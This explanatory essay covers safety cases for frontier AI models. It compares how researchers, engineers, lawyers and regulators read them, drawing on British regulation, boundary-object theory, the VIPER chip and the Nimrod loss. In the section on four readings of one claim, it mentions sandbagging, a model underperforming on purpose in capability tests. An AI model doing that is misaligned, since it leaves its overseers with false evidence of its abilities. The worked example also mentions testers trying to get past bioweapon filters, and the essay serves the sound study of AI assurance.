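# How safety cases are shared between machine-learning researchers, engineers, lawyers and regulators

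## What a safety case is and how four professions read it

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Organisations that build or run nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write safety cases to persuade someone else, usually a regulator or a customer, to let them go ahead. The more general term "assurance case" also covers arguments of the same form about security, reliability or other properties. In the past few years, researchers and some developers have applied this form of argument to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

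Machine-learning researchers write most of the safety arguments for frontier models. Their readers include safety engineers, company lawyers, outside reviewers, regulators and, after something has gone wrong, judges. These readers differ in their training and in what they count as good evidence, so they can have different questions about the same sentence.

### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence writes its standard *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) into its contracts. The standard requires a supplier's safety case to be "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument and evidence must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

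In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) identify four parts in an older version of that wording. The claim, which they call the objective, is that the system is safe enough. It must describe this outcome, so a statement that the developer used the best available tests would not qualify. The evidence consists of test results, analyses, operating records and expert judgements. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to believe the claim. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as the system's version, users and safeguards. Readers presume that the system is unsafe, and the writer has to persuade them otherwise.

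People who write safety cases tend to neglect the argument. Kelly (2003) remarks in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. He describes safety cases that contain hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine into an accident) but leave the reader to guess how these bear on safety.

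### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a model, M. The company's researchers have one threat model in mind, which is a description of how a model could contribute to harm. In this one, someone without training uses M to make a biological weapon. A very small safety case might run as follows.

| Part | Shape | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Rectangle | M, offered to the public through the company's own online service, does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping someone make a biological weapon |
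| Strategy | Parallelogram | Divide users' requests into those on a list of restricted topics and all others |
| Sub-claim 1 | Rectangle | Outside the restricted topics, M helps a novice no more than an internet search does |
| Evidence 1 | Circle | Report of a trial comparing novices who had M with novices who had only the internet |
| Sub-claim 2 | Rectangle | On the restricted topics, filters stop M's answers before they reach the user |
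| Evidence 2 | Circle | Report by outside testers who tried to get past the filters |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Nobody outside the company can obtain M's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model |

The shapes come from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, sets out the rules. The top claim is at the top of the page. Lines with solid arrowheads, meaning "supported by", run down from it through the parallelogram to the two sub-claims, and from each sub-claim to its circle. A line with a hollow arrowhead, meaning "in the context of", joins the top claim to the oval. The lines may not form a loop, because a claim would then support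 itself.

Whoever draws this diagram asserts that if both sub-claims are true, the top claim is true. The oval applies to everything beneath the claim it is attached to, and its content is what the working group calls "intentionally unsubstantiated". This matters because a thief who had M's weights could run the model without filters, and sub-claim 2 would be irrelevant to that use.

Kelly recommends the notation because free text makes it hard to ensure that everyone involved understands the argument in the same way. A diagram also helps readers find the step they object to. For example, a reader could accept both reports and still reject the strategy because they think the list of restricted topics has gaps. But the working group adds that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

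Buhl and colleagues' own sketch is fuller and rests on an "inability argument", the argument that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. For more capable models, they expect developers to argue from safeguards, as sub-claim 2 does. Their sketch defines "unacceptable" as an annual probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

Frontier developers publish two other kinds of document that overlap with safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It applies to all the company's frontier models, while a safety case concerns one system in one use. In a risk report, a developer argues how large the risks from particular models are, and why.

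### From rules to goals

Safety cases developed in British industrial regulation. Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, an article from a safety consultancy, traces the idea to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still requires nuclear operators, as a licence condition, to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Safety cases came to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform burned in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Thompson and Taylor (2018) reprint that recommendation in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* Regulations requiring these safety cases took effect from 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British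 workplace-safety regulator.

Before this change, regulators mostly wrote detailed, prescriptive codes, and an operator claimed to be safe because it had followed them. Kelly points out that the companies behind Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash knew about safety and had standards, but had failed to show that they had thought the dangers through systematically. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets the aim, and the operator chooses the means and must argue that they achieve it.

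*Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012), a paper for American regulators, illustrates the difference with a dispute over BP's Texas City refinery. In late 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed to fine BP $87 million, partly because old relief valves did not meet an industry performance standard. BP's lawyers replied that the standard was only a "recommended practice", and that existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. Hopkins argues that this reply is of little use where an operator has a general duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, because the court no longer has to decide whether a particular rule applied. He adds that safety cases still involve prescription, contrary to a common American belief, because an operator must name the technical standards it will follow and the regulator can then enforce them.

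It is hard to tell whether goal-based regulation prevents more accidents. Researchers HSE commissioned to study the onshore regime reported in 2006 finding no direct evidence that major-accident risk had fallen. They would not have expected to find such evidence, because major accidents are so rare.

### ALARP and residual risk

British operators must usually reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own new staff, takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two.

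Under ALARP, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it averts. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject such a precaution. HSE gives two clear examples: spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to save five workers from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. HSE offers no formula for cases in between, though the larger the initial risk, the further it allows the cost to exceed the benefit before the measure stops being required. If a risk is high enough to be intolerable, the Ministry of Defence requires its people to reduce it whatever the cost.

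In most workplaces, inspectors compare what the company has done with recognised good practice, and nobody weighs the risk against the sacrifice afresh. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, and then the company and the inspectors have to weigh the two directly. If British law's test applied to model M, much of the discussion would probably involve this direct weighing. For example, they might discuss whether a further filter would be worth having if it also turned away thousands of biology students.

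Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. HSE tells its staff that ALARP does not mean zero risk and that harm will sometimes happen even when a company has met the test. In the example, the residual risk includes the chance that someone gets past the filters in a way the testers missed. A named person or body has to accept this risk. In British defence, the contractor who writes the safety case cannot accept it. Only an "accountable person", someone with the power to take executive decisions about safety, may judge that a risk is tolerable and ALARP.

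### Four readings of one claim

Take the top claim again: M "does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping someone make a biological weapon".

A machine-learning researcher will probably turn first to the trial behind sub-claim 1 and ask whether it drew out everything that M can do. The novices may have written poor prompts, or M might do much better with scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. M might even have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a UK AI Security Institute article by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists both sandbagging and elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability) among the recurring problems in sketching safety cases. One success shows that a model has an ability, but even a long run of failures is only weak evidence that it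 lacks one. The 2024 sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore adds a margin to allow for a year of better prompting and scaffolding and a good deal of further training. Once the model has used up the margin, the developer must write a new case.

Researchers have not agreed on how strongly an evaluation can support a safety case. Researchers at the institute list how far test results generalise and how to quantify confidence in an argument as open problems. They conclude that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model.

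A safety engineer would find the example incomplete for other reasons. It doesn't list the hazards, which are the potential sources of harm. The Ministry of Defence expects a contractor to identify every failure mode that might contribute to a hazard, including human error and unauthorised electronic access, and to estimate how likely each one is. For M, these might include a filter that is down for maintenance, an employee who exempts a customer from it, or an update that changes the model after the trial. The contractor must also cover the system's whole life, from concept to disposal, and look for counter-evidence, which is evidence that could refute a safety claim.

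Design decisions come under the same scrutiny. The ministry ranks safeguards in order of preference, from eliminating the hazard at the top to monitoring at the bottom. An engineer used to that ranking would ask why the company relies on filters, and whether it could have left the dangerous material out of M's training data.

Suppose the outside testers made 1,000 independent attempts on the filters and none succeeded. They could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attempts would succeed. At that upper limit, 10,000 attempts a year could let 30 through. Estimating the yearly probability of mass death also requires estimates of how many people will try and how many of those who get an answer could act on it, which no test of M supplies.

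Engineers disagree about how much of this to demand. The ministry accepts qualitative estimates where numbers are impracticable, and it allows methods for finding unsafe control actions rather than failed components. It also recognises that a contractor may be unable to trace safety requirements through to a machine-learning system's software and must then find another argument. Some engineers distrust safety cases altogether. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who think they give false assurance because they are so hard to write and review well. They also cite a survey in which most practitioners judged safety cases effective.

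A lawyer reads the top claim as something that someone may one day have to prove. The burden of proof determines who must prove it, and the standard of proof determines how strongly. HSE's *Proving the offence* explains that the prosecution in an English criminal trial normally has to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. A claimant in a civil case only has to prove a claim "on the balance of probabilities", meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* reverses the criminal burden of proof on one question. Once the prosecution has shown that the accused owed a duty and exposed people to a risk, the accused must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

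The Court of Appeal upheld this rule in *R v AH Ltd & Anor* (2021), a case about a nursing-home resident who died of burns from scalding bathwater. It followed an earlier ruling, *R v Davies*, which reasoned that the facts lie within the defendant's knowledge and that in complicated cases the defendant may hold the only relevant expertise. Both reasons would apply well to a frontier developer. The judges in *Davies* acknowledged that under this rule a jury may convict while a reasonable doubt remains.

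A standard of proof is different from a risk threshold. The company's claim about M includes a risk threshold of "one in ten million per year". The civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", is how sure a court must be that the claim is true. A company could meet that standard and still leave a 40% chance that the real risk is far higher than it said, which few engineers would accept.

Lawyers also care about what the words commit the company to. In 2023 the Ministry of Defence changed every "should" in its requirements to "shall", to avoid what it called commercial ambiguity. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance for its own project teams, recommends safety cases partly because written evidence carries more weight in common law than spoken testimony. That evidence can also be used against whoever wrote it. A company lawyer might want "does not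 pose" softened to "in our judgement does not pose", and would worry about the flat statement that nobody outside can obtain the weights, because a claimant could quote it after a theft. Safety frameworks need the same care now that some of them have legal force.

Lawyers disagree among themselves, as the other professions do. Counsel for AH Ltd argued that reasonable practicability is an element of the offence, so the prosecution should have to prove it, and that HSE has ample powers to investigate. The court thought itself bound by the House of Lords' approval of *Davies*. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the safety trade magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards*, the source of the gross-disproportion test, was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act. HSE finds little guidance from the courts on what ALARP means, whereas Hopkins thinks the case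 law is fairly clear.

A regulator has to reach a decision and then defend it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* directs attention to whether a safety case meets the requirements of applicable law, so an inspector can do little with the word "unacceptable" until someone ties it to a legal test. Under ALARP, which provides such a test, an operator who proposes less than good practice has not reduced the risk far enough. Hopkins regards this as the regulator's main leverage for a refusal. But HSE tells its staff not to enforce a higher standard merely because a few firms have adopted it. By that reasoning, one developer's stronger filters would not in themselves justify turning down model M. The regulator would need to name a precaution that the company had left out, and be ready for the company's evidence that the precaution's cost was grossly disproportionate.

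Hopkins wants regulators with enough expertise to talk as equals to a company's risk managers, and with salaries to match, because otherwise acceptance of a safety case becomes a formality. But regulators disagree about how to use such expertise and how closely to involve themselves. HSE promoted numerical cost-benefit analysis when offshore safety cases were introduced, then moved back towards relying on good practice. Hopkins welcomes the change, because a pipeline company that valued lives by national income could use cost-benefit analysis to justify spending far less on safety in Nigeria than in Japan. In the United States, a presidential commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout recommended something like the North Sea approach. The director of the American offshore regulator nevertheless said that his agency would carry out "very few audits" of companies' new safety systems, so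 that the companies would focus on managing themselves. Hopkins, by contrast, expects a safety-case regime to fail without a competent regulator to scrutinise the cases.

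## Boundary objects and trading zones: how groups cooperate without sharing meanings

The researcher, engineer, lawyer and regulator who read the claim about model M can act on it without agreeing on what it means. People in different occupations often work together this way, and since the 1980s sociologists and historians of science have studied how they do it. The two best-known concepts from this work, the boundary object and the trading zone, come from studies of cooperation that went well. Research on missiles, climate models and a disputed microchip helps to explain why cooperation sometimes goes badly.

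### The museum at Berkeley

A boundary object is something shared by several groups that all of them can recognise and each can use in its own way. Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the idea in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. In *some thoughts on boundary objects*, Star (1997) recalled wanting to know how people cooperate over time when they share an object but define and use it differently.

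Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell to run it. Grinnell wanted to work out which features of the environment limit where a species can live. He needed many animals from across California, each with an exact record of where it came from. Hobby collectors, trappers and farmers could supply them, but few of them had any reason to care about his theory. Alexander did not much care about it either. She wanted a well-preserved collection of Californian animals for posterity.

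A dead bird with a good label satisfied everyone involved. For the collector it was the result of an enjoyable camping trip and a contribution to conservation, for the trapper it was worth money, and for Grinnell it was a point on a map. Star and Griesemer define boundary objects as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Groups define the object loosely when they use it together, and each group defines it more tightly for its own work.

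Star and Griesemer found four kinds of boundary object at the museum. The collection was a repository, from which people could take what they needed without discussing their purposes. The concept of a species was an "ideal type", vague enough to fit many specimens without describing any of them exactly. Maps of California had the same outline for everyone, but collectors filled theirs with trails and campsites, while biologists filled theirs with ecological zones. The fourth kind was the standardised form that collectors filled in when they caught an animal.

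The forms belonged to a wider set of standard methods, which Star and Griesemer credit as much as the boundary objects for making cooperation possible. Grinnell told collectors how to preserve an animal and what to write in the notebook, including the habitat and the time of capture, but he didn't need to explain why. Collectors could follow the instructions without knowing any evolutionary biology, and biologists could use the results. Grinnell also had to keep the rules simple enough that people would still want to collect animals for him on camping trips.

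Star and Griesemer conclude that cooperation does not require consensus. They admit that the surviving records cover the director and the sponsor more fully than the collectors, so the museum may have been less harmonious than it looks. The museum also had an advantage that safety cases lack, because the different uses did not conflict. A trapper's payment did not depend on whether Grinnell's ecology was right, but a regulator who licenses a system because it is "safe" depends on what the author of the safety case meant by the word, and on whether the evidence supports that meaning.

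Other researchers took up the concept eagerly, and Star came to think they were misusing it. She objected in an article published in French as *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010). She thought they had concentrated on how people can interpret one object in several ways and had neglected the rest of the model. One of her examples was the American flag. Stoytcheva's *The American flag in context* explains that people do see different things in the flag, but that this is not very interesting. The concept becomes useful for studying the networks of people whose work the flag connects.

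According to *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, Star required the groups using a boundary object to share a task, which she called an "information and work requirement". The groups must also move back and forth between the loose common version of the object and their own precise versions. Moore quotes her remark that administrators and regulatory agencies often try to control this movement and make the two versions equivalent. A regulator would do this if it issued a template for safety cases and then treated a completed template as proof of safety.

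### Radar and contact languages

Specimens can pass between people who hardly speak to each other, but the historian of physics Peter Galison, in *Trading Zone* (1999), was interested in people who had to talk. A trading zone is a setting in which groups with different methods and vocabularies coordinate locally without adopting each other's outlook. Galison took the idea from anthropologists, who had described peoples that traded successfully while disagreeing about what the goods were for. His *Trading with the Enemy* (2010) gives the example of a salt shaker exchanged for a statuette. The traders only have to agree to the swap, even though the statuette may be sacred to one and merely decorative to the other.

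His main case is the Radiation Laboratory, which opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 1940 to develop microwave radar. Microwaves are about as long as ordinary electrical components, so energy leaked out of the circuits and radio engineers' standard calculations no longer applied. Theoretical physicists could describe what was happening with Maxwell's equations, the general laws of electricity and magnetism, but nobody could solve those equations from scratch for every pipe and cavity in a radar set.

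The physicist Julian Schwinger and his colleagues got round this by working out the physics of a component and then replacing it, on paper, with an "equivalent circuit". This was an imaginary arrangement of ordinary parts that would give the same output for the same input, so engineers could use algebra they already knew. Galison insists that this was not translation, because the new terms had belonged to neither group before.

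The physicists also took ideas from the engineers. Schwinger learned from them to leave out whatever did not affect the output, and after the war he used the same approach to get finite predictions from quantum electrodynamics. Galison suspects that the engineers, who had lower status, supplied the rules of calculation while the physicists supplied the terms. Some linguists have found a similar division when peoples of unequal power develop a common language, though Galison doubts that this pattern is universal.

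Linguists call such a language a pidgin if people have simplified it from at least two languages for a limited purpose, such as trade, and nobody speaks it as a mother tongue. A pidgin becomes a creole when it is rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. Coercion can help a contact language spread. In what is now Papua New Guinea, Motu speakers simplified their language for trading partners, and the British colonial police later took over and extended this version. By analogy, the laboratory's mixture of field theory and circuit diagrams was something like a pidgin, and a new discipline that trains its own students is more like a creole.

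The smallest trading zone Galison describes was a single number. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists (physicists who model particles as tiny strings) each calculated how many curves of a certain kind there are in a particular geometric space. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. Neither group understood the other's method, but both could see that the answers differed. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, corrected it and got the physicists' number. Joint papers and conferences followed. Few sentences in a safety case make it this easy for readers from two professions to discover that one of them is wrong.

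The radar groups also benefited from sharing rooms. One physicist at the laboratory complained that seminars lacked detail and that written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread". *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* takes the laboratory as its model and argues that large, unusual projects practically have to create a common language through interaction. A safety case is a written report that often passes between organisations that meet only occasionally. The European Union's regulatory sandboxes are more like the laboratory, because developers can test AI systems there under a regulator's supervision.

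People also simplify what they give other groups. Galison describes a two-volume physics textbook from the 1960s. The volume for experimenters contained rules for calculating results, while the volume for theorists contained the proofs and the cases where the rules fail. He calls the experimenters' version "out-talk", the regularised speech that people use with outsiders. An experimenter can do good work without knowing the exceptions, but they may be the most important part for the reader of a safety case.

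### The VIPER microprocessor

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), a microprocessor for systems in which a fault could kill people. Charter Technologies took a licence to exploit the technology, and publicity presented VIPER's design as mathematically proved correct. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells the story in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001).

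The proof concerned a chain of four descriptions. The top one specified what each of the processor's instructions should do. The second described the main steps the processor goes through, the third set out its functional blocks, and the fourth was a circuit of logic gates from which a manufacturer could make the chip. A complete proof would show that each lower description met the requirements of the one above it.

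Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a theorem-proving program called HOL to prove the link between the top two descriptions. She finished only part of the proof for the plan of blocks. RSRE checked the gates against that plan mainly by systematic simulation. Nobody could prove the last step, from circuit diagram to silicon, because silicon is not a mathematical object. Cohn explained these limits in print in 1989 and warned that it was dangerous to take talk of proof to mean that the design could not fail.

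NASA commissioned a review from Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt of Computational Logic, a company in Texas. They reported in 1990 that RSRE had simulated the chip extensively and checked it informally, as good engineers do with other chips, but that this was not formal verification. Some engineers thought this standard was too strict. Martyn Thomas of the software company Praxis argued that if only deduction with a theorem prover counted as proof, most of mathematics would be unproved.

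Charter sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court in January 1991, alleging that claims about the proof had misled the company. The ministry contested the allegations. Charter went into liquidation before trial, so no judge ruled on what a customer may take "proved correct" to mean.

Like the museum's birds, the proof had several uses. It was a research problem for Cohn, evidence of safety for RSRE and a selling point for Charter. But Charter's use of it depended on how much Cohn had proved.

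### Why readers misjudge a technical claim

In articles from 2002 and 2004, Paul Carlile, a management researcher who studied product development at a car-parts maker, distinguishes three barriers between groups. Each barrier needs a different remedy, and VIPER's makers and buyers faced all three.

| Barrier | What helps | In the VIPER dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Different vocabulary | A glossary or a common format | Few buyers could read the notation of a theorem prover |
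| Different interpretation | People explain what they mean and check that others have understood | "Proof" could mean a finished deduction, or a mixture of deduction and simulation |
| Different interests | Negotiation, in which someone gives something up | A narrower claim would have been harder to sell |

A glossary does little to overcome the second barrier if each group has written its own. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (Mansi and Riedl, 2024) gives an example. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen call an algorithm "interpretable" if people can follow its workings directly, and "explainable" if someone has to add an explanation afterwards. The computer scientists Abdul and colleagues use "interpretable machine learning" for the added explanations and "explainable AI" for a wider category that includes them. A lawyer and a computer scientist could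 therefore agree to require an "interpretable" model while the lawyer expects one that people can follow directly and the computer scientist expects one with added explanations.

Mansi and Riedl want researchers to design boundary objects, such as annotated prototypes, to help the two professions understand each other. These could well reduce misreadings, but better understanding will not remove a conflict of interests and may make it more obvious.

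Readers can also be more certain of a claim than the people who produced it. MacKenzie found this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of how engineers and officials judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers closest to the guidance systems had some doubts. People committed to the missile programme who only used its figures had the fewest doubts, and those who opposed it or favoured a rival weapon had the most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

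VIPER fits this pattern fairly well. Cohn was careful, the people promoting the chip were confident, and Brock and Hunt, whose company had its own theorem prover, were sceptical. But Charter complained that the claims had come from the ministry, whose laboratory designed the chip. If so, being close to the work did not make everyone cautious.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen raised a similar objection in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), after years of fieldwork among climate modellers in the United States. She found that some modellers spoke of their simulations as if they were observations, and were reluctant to dwell on weaknesses in models their careers depended on. Atmospheric scientists who worked mainly with observations could be more critical, although they had not built the models. She also found it hard to say who counted as a model's producer, since each modeller built one part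 and took much of the rest on trust.

The two accounts suggest different places to look when readers of a safety case don't know its weaknesses. If MacKenzie is right, the author knows the weaknesses and later readers lose sight of them. Lahsen's findings suggest that the author may never have written them down. A large AI evaluation, with dozens of people contributing code, test questions and judgements, could easily have both problems.

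To find the weaknesses in a safety case, a reader needs to know what to ask. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, fluency in the field's language without that ability. Collins had spent many years talking to physicists who look for gravitational waves. In a test published in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine other physicists tried to identify who had written which answers. Seven could not decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

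Someone with this kind of fluency could have asked Charter's suppliers which links in the chain Cohn had proved. Checking whether a proof was sound would have required practical expertise, which NASA's reviewers had because they worked on hardware verification themselves. No regulator can be fluent in every specialism behind an airliner. The sociologist John Downer argues that aviation regulators therefore judge the people who build the technology instead of the technology.

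### When the meaning is not yet settled

Grinnell had the authority to decide what a proper specimen record looked like. In *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, Lee (2007) studies what happens when nobody has that authority. She spent a year watching curators, educators and designers plan a travelling museum exhibition about dogs. They had little experience of working together on anything so large, and no agreed procedure.

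The exhibit designer drew a "concept map", a diagram of bubbles that grouped the exhibition's topics and ranked them by importance. He meant it partly for discussing the content with the curators, but the educators thought he only needed it for the visual design. When the curators started moving the bubbles around, the educators realised they would have to rewrite labels they had already finished. Meanwhile, the man in charge of building the exhibits couldn't get a clear list of what to build, so he cut up his colleagues' documents without telling them and pasted together his own.

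Lee calls such things boundary negotiating artifacts. They help groups settle meanings and a division of labour. She thinks that boundary objects, by contrast, depend on existing standards, and notes that standardisation is part of the definition of two of Star and Griesemer's four kinds. She discusses Beth Bechky's study of a semiconductor equipment company, where assemblers could not understand the engineers' drawings without further explanation. Lee argues that the drawings were not boundary objects, because a boundary object by definition meets the information needs of every group that uses it. Many researchers would instead call them boundary objects that failed.

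Her distinction is a matter of degree. She expects boundary objects mainly in routine or simple work and negotiating artifacts in new, complicated work, and she suggests that a negotiating artifact may later become a boundary object. A nuclear safety case, which has decades of precedent, is probably closer to the museum's specimen forms. The case for model M looks more like the concept map, because its readers have not agreed how many failed attempts are enough to conclude that a model lacks an ability, or who should decide. Treating the meaning of such a document as settled would be roughly the same mistake as the use of the word "proof" in VIPER's publicity.

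### Are AI safety cases boundary objects?

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* (Teixeira et al., 2024) applies both concepts to AI, describing a safety case as a boundary object in a trading zone between basic science, applied science and governance. Applied scientists see it as something to build from evaluations and other experiments. Basic researchers, who want to understand how AI systems work, can use it as a practical goal when choosing questions. Policymakers want standards they can write into law, and regulators need to understand the argument well enough to check whether developers have complied.

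Teixeira and colleagues take wartime radar as their model, and they use nuclear power to explain what AI lacks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the designers of a new reactor to show that its core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. Its guidance covers the methods and assumptions they may use, and the calculation rests on well-established physics. Teixeira and colleagues think that estimating the risk from an advanced AI system today is like estimating the risk from a reactor without nuclear physics. They hope that the gaps in safety cases will guide basic research, and that the results will make better safety cases possible.

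This is a reasonable plan for research but a less accurate description of how people use safety cases now. The paper itself calls robust safety cases for sufficiently advanced AI "hypothetical objects". They could still be boundary objects, because Star and Griesemer include abstract ones, such as the concept of a species. The idea of a good safety case could guide researchers before anyone has written one. But a regulator has to approve or reject an actual document, which may not contain what the decision requires.

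The two theories are also difficult to combine because they apply under different conditions. Boundary objects let groups work mostly apart, as long as they share a task and some methods. Trading zones depend on repeated contact, during which people develop a local language. Teixeira and colleagues hope that safety cases will let the groups cooperate without already speaking the same language. But they also say that some mutual understanding may be necessary before trading can begin, and they propose translating obscure research for applied scientists. If that understanding is necessary, a safety case is not enough on its own to produce the cooperation they hope for.

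The theories can still be combined. In a 2007 article, Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman treat cooperation through a boundary object as one form of trading zone. Other trading zones rely on interactional expertise, a new common language or coercion. On this view, a safety case can be called both a boundary object and a trading zone, but one has to explain how the trade works in each setting. A researcher and an engineer in the same company might develop a common language over several years. The relationship is different between a regulator who can refuse permission and a developer who would rather not disclose much.

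Teixeira and colleagues say little about this sort of conflict. Their sketch leaves out company lawyers and judges, and it treats governments mainly as partners who need standards. Galison accepts that people can trade on unequal terms, but the physicists and engineers he studied were all trying to win the same war. A developer who wants to release a model and a regulator who may have to stop it face Carlile's third barrier, and more basic science would not remove it.

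### Counterfeit boundary objects

Groups can also fail to notice that they understand a term differently. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) calls a term a "counterfeit boundary object" when groups read it in incompatible ways and each wrongly believes that the others share its reading.

Their examples are words that AI governance has borrowed from psychology, such as "learning", "memory" and "trust". To a psychologist, learning implies that experience changes a person who persists over time. Developers change a model's weights during training, but the weights stay fixed while the deployed model answers users. Someone who hears that an AI agent "learns" from its conversations may expect it to mature as an employee would, and give it more responsibility than it should have.

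The paper is a conceptual analysis, and its evidence that such words cause bad decisions is thin. It opens with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared love for a journalist in February 2023. Microsoft said long conversations could make the model "confused", and it limited their length. The authors think this vocabulary made some technical remedies harder to see, but acknowledge they cannot show that different words would have led to different decisions.

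They also say that groups sharing a genuine boundary object know that their readings of it differ. Star and Griesemer's original account set no such condition. In it, a trapper could sell Grinnell a specimen without knowing or caring what Grinnell would do with it. The trapper's ignorance did no harm because he didn't rely on anything Grinnell believed. Such ignorance becomes dangerous when one group bases a decision on a meaning that the other never intended.

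VIPER shows that the mistake can also be one-sided. The word "proof" suggested certainty because of its use in mathematics, much as Lasser-Chere and colleagues would expect. But Cohn, who helped produce the proof, knew that outsiders might read too much into the word, and said so in print. If Charter was misled, it was misled about something that at least Cohn understood well. This doesn't quite fit the definition of a counterfeit boundary object, which requires both sides to be mistaken. One-sided mistakes are probably more common in safety cases, and lawyers will care whether the better-informed side should have corrected the other.

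### Five questions to ask of a safety case

When a safety argument passes from one profession to another, five questions help to establish what happened to its meaning.

1. What did one group hand to the other? It might be the whole argument, a summary, a test report or a single rating. A customer who received VIPER's publicity did not thereby receive Cohn's account of what she had proved.
2. What did the reader need it for? A research colleague may want to improve a test, while a regulator has to decide whether to allow a release. The same document can be good enough for one purpose and useless for the other.
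3. What did people drop or alter on the way? Exceptions, assumptions and limits on scope are easy to lose when someone writes for outsiders. It is also worth checking whether they were in the original.
4. Did the parties know that their readings differed? If they did, they could negotiate or allow for the difference. If only one side knew, it matters whether that side said so, and to whom.
5. Could the reader send it back? Grinnell could withhold money or scientific recognition from collectors whose specimens fell short of his standards. Bechky's assemblers could get the engineers to explain a drawing or show them the physical part. Charter took its complaint to the High Court, and ran out of money before anyone heard it.

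## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that no reader checked

On 2 September 2006 RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 had flown with the RAF since 1969. About eighteen months before the fire, the Ministry of Defence and two companies had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet.

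Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident, and he calls the actual one "a lamentable job from start to finish". Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers and worked on the ministry's premises with some of its staff, but has no doubt that the review was independent. The review singled out ten people for significant criticism, including two former heads of the ministry's logistics organisation.

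### A fire that may have needed no broken part

The danger built up over twenty years. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried very hot air to help start the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning system that drew on this duct, so the pipe was now hot during flight as well. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. During refuelling, fuel could overflow from a tank through a valve, run back along the outside of the aircraft, seep in through the joints and reach the hot pipe.

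Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the pipe ignited the fire, but he was less sure where the fuel came from. The presence of enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. A military board of inquiry had thought an overflow and a leaking fuel coupling equally likely, but Haddon-Cave favoured the overflow because of new evidence.

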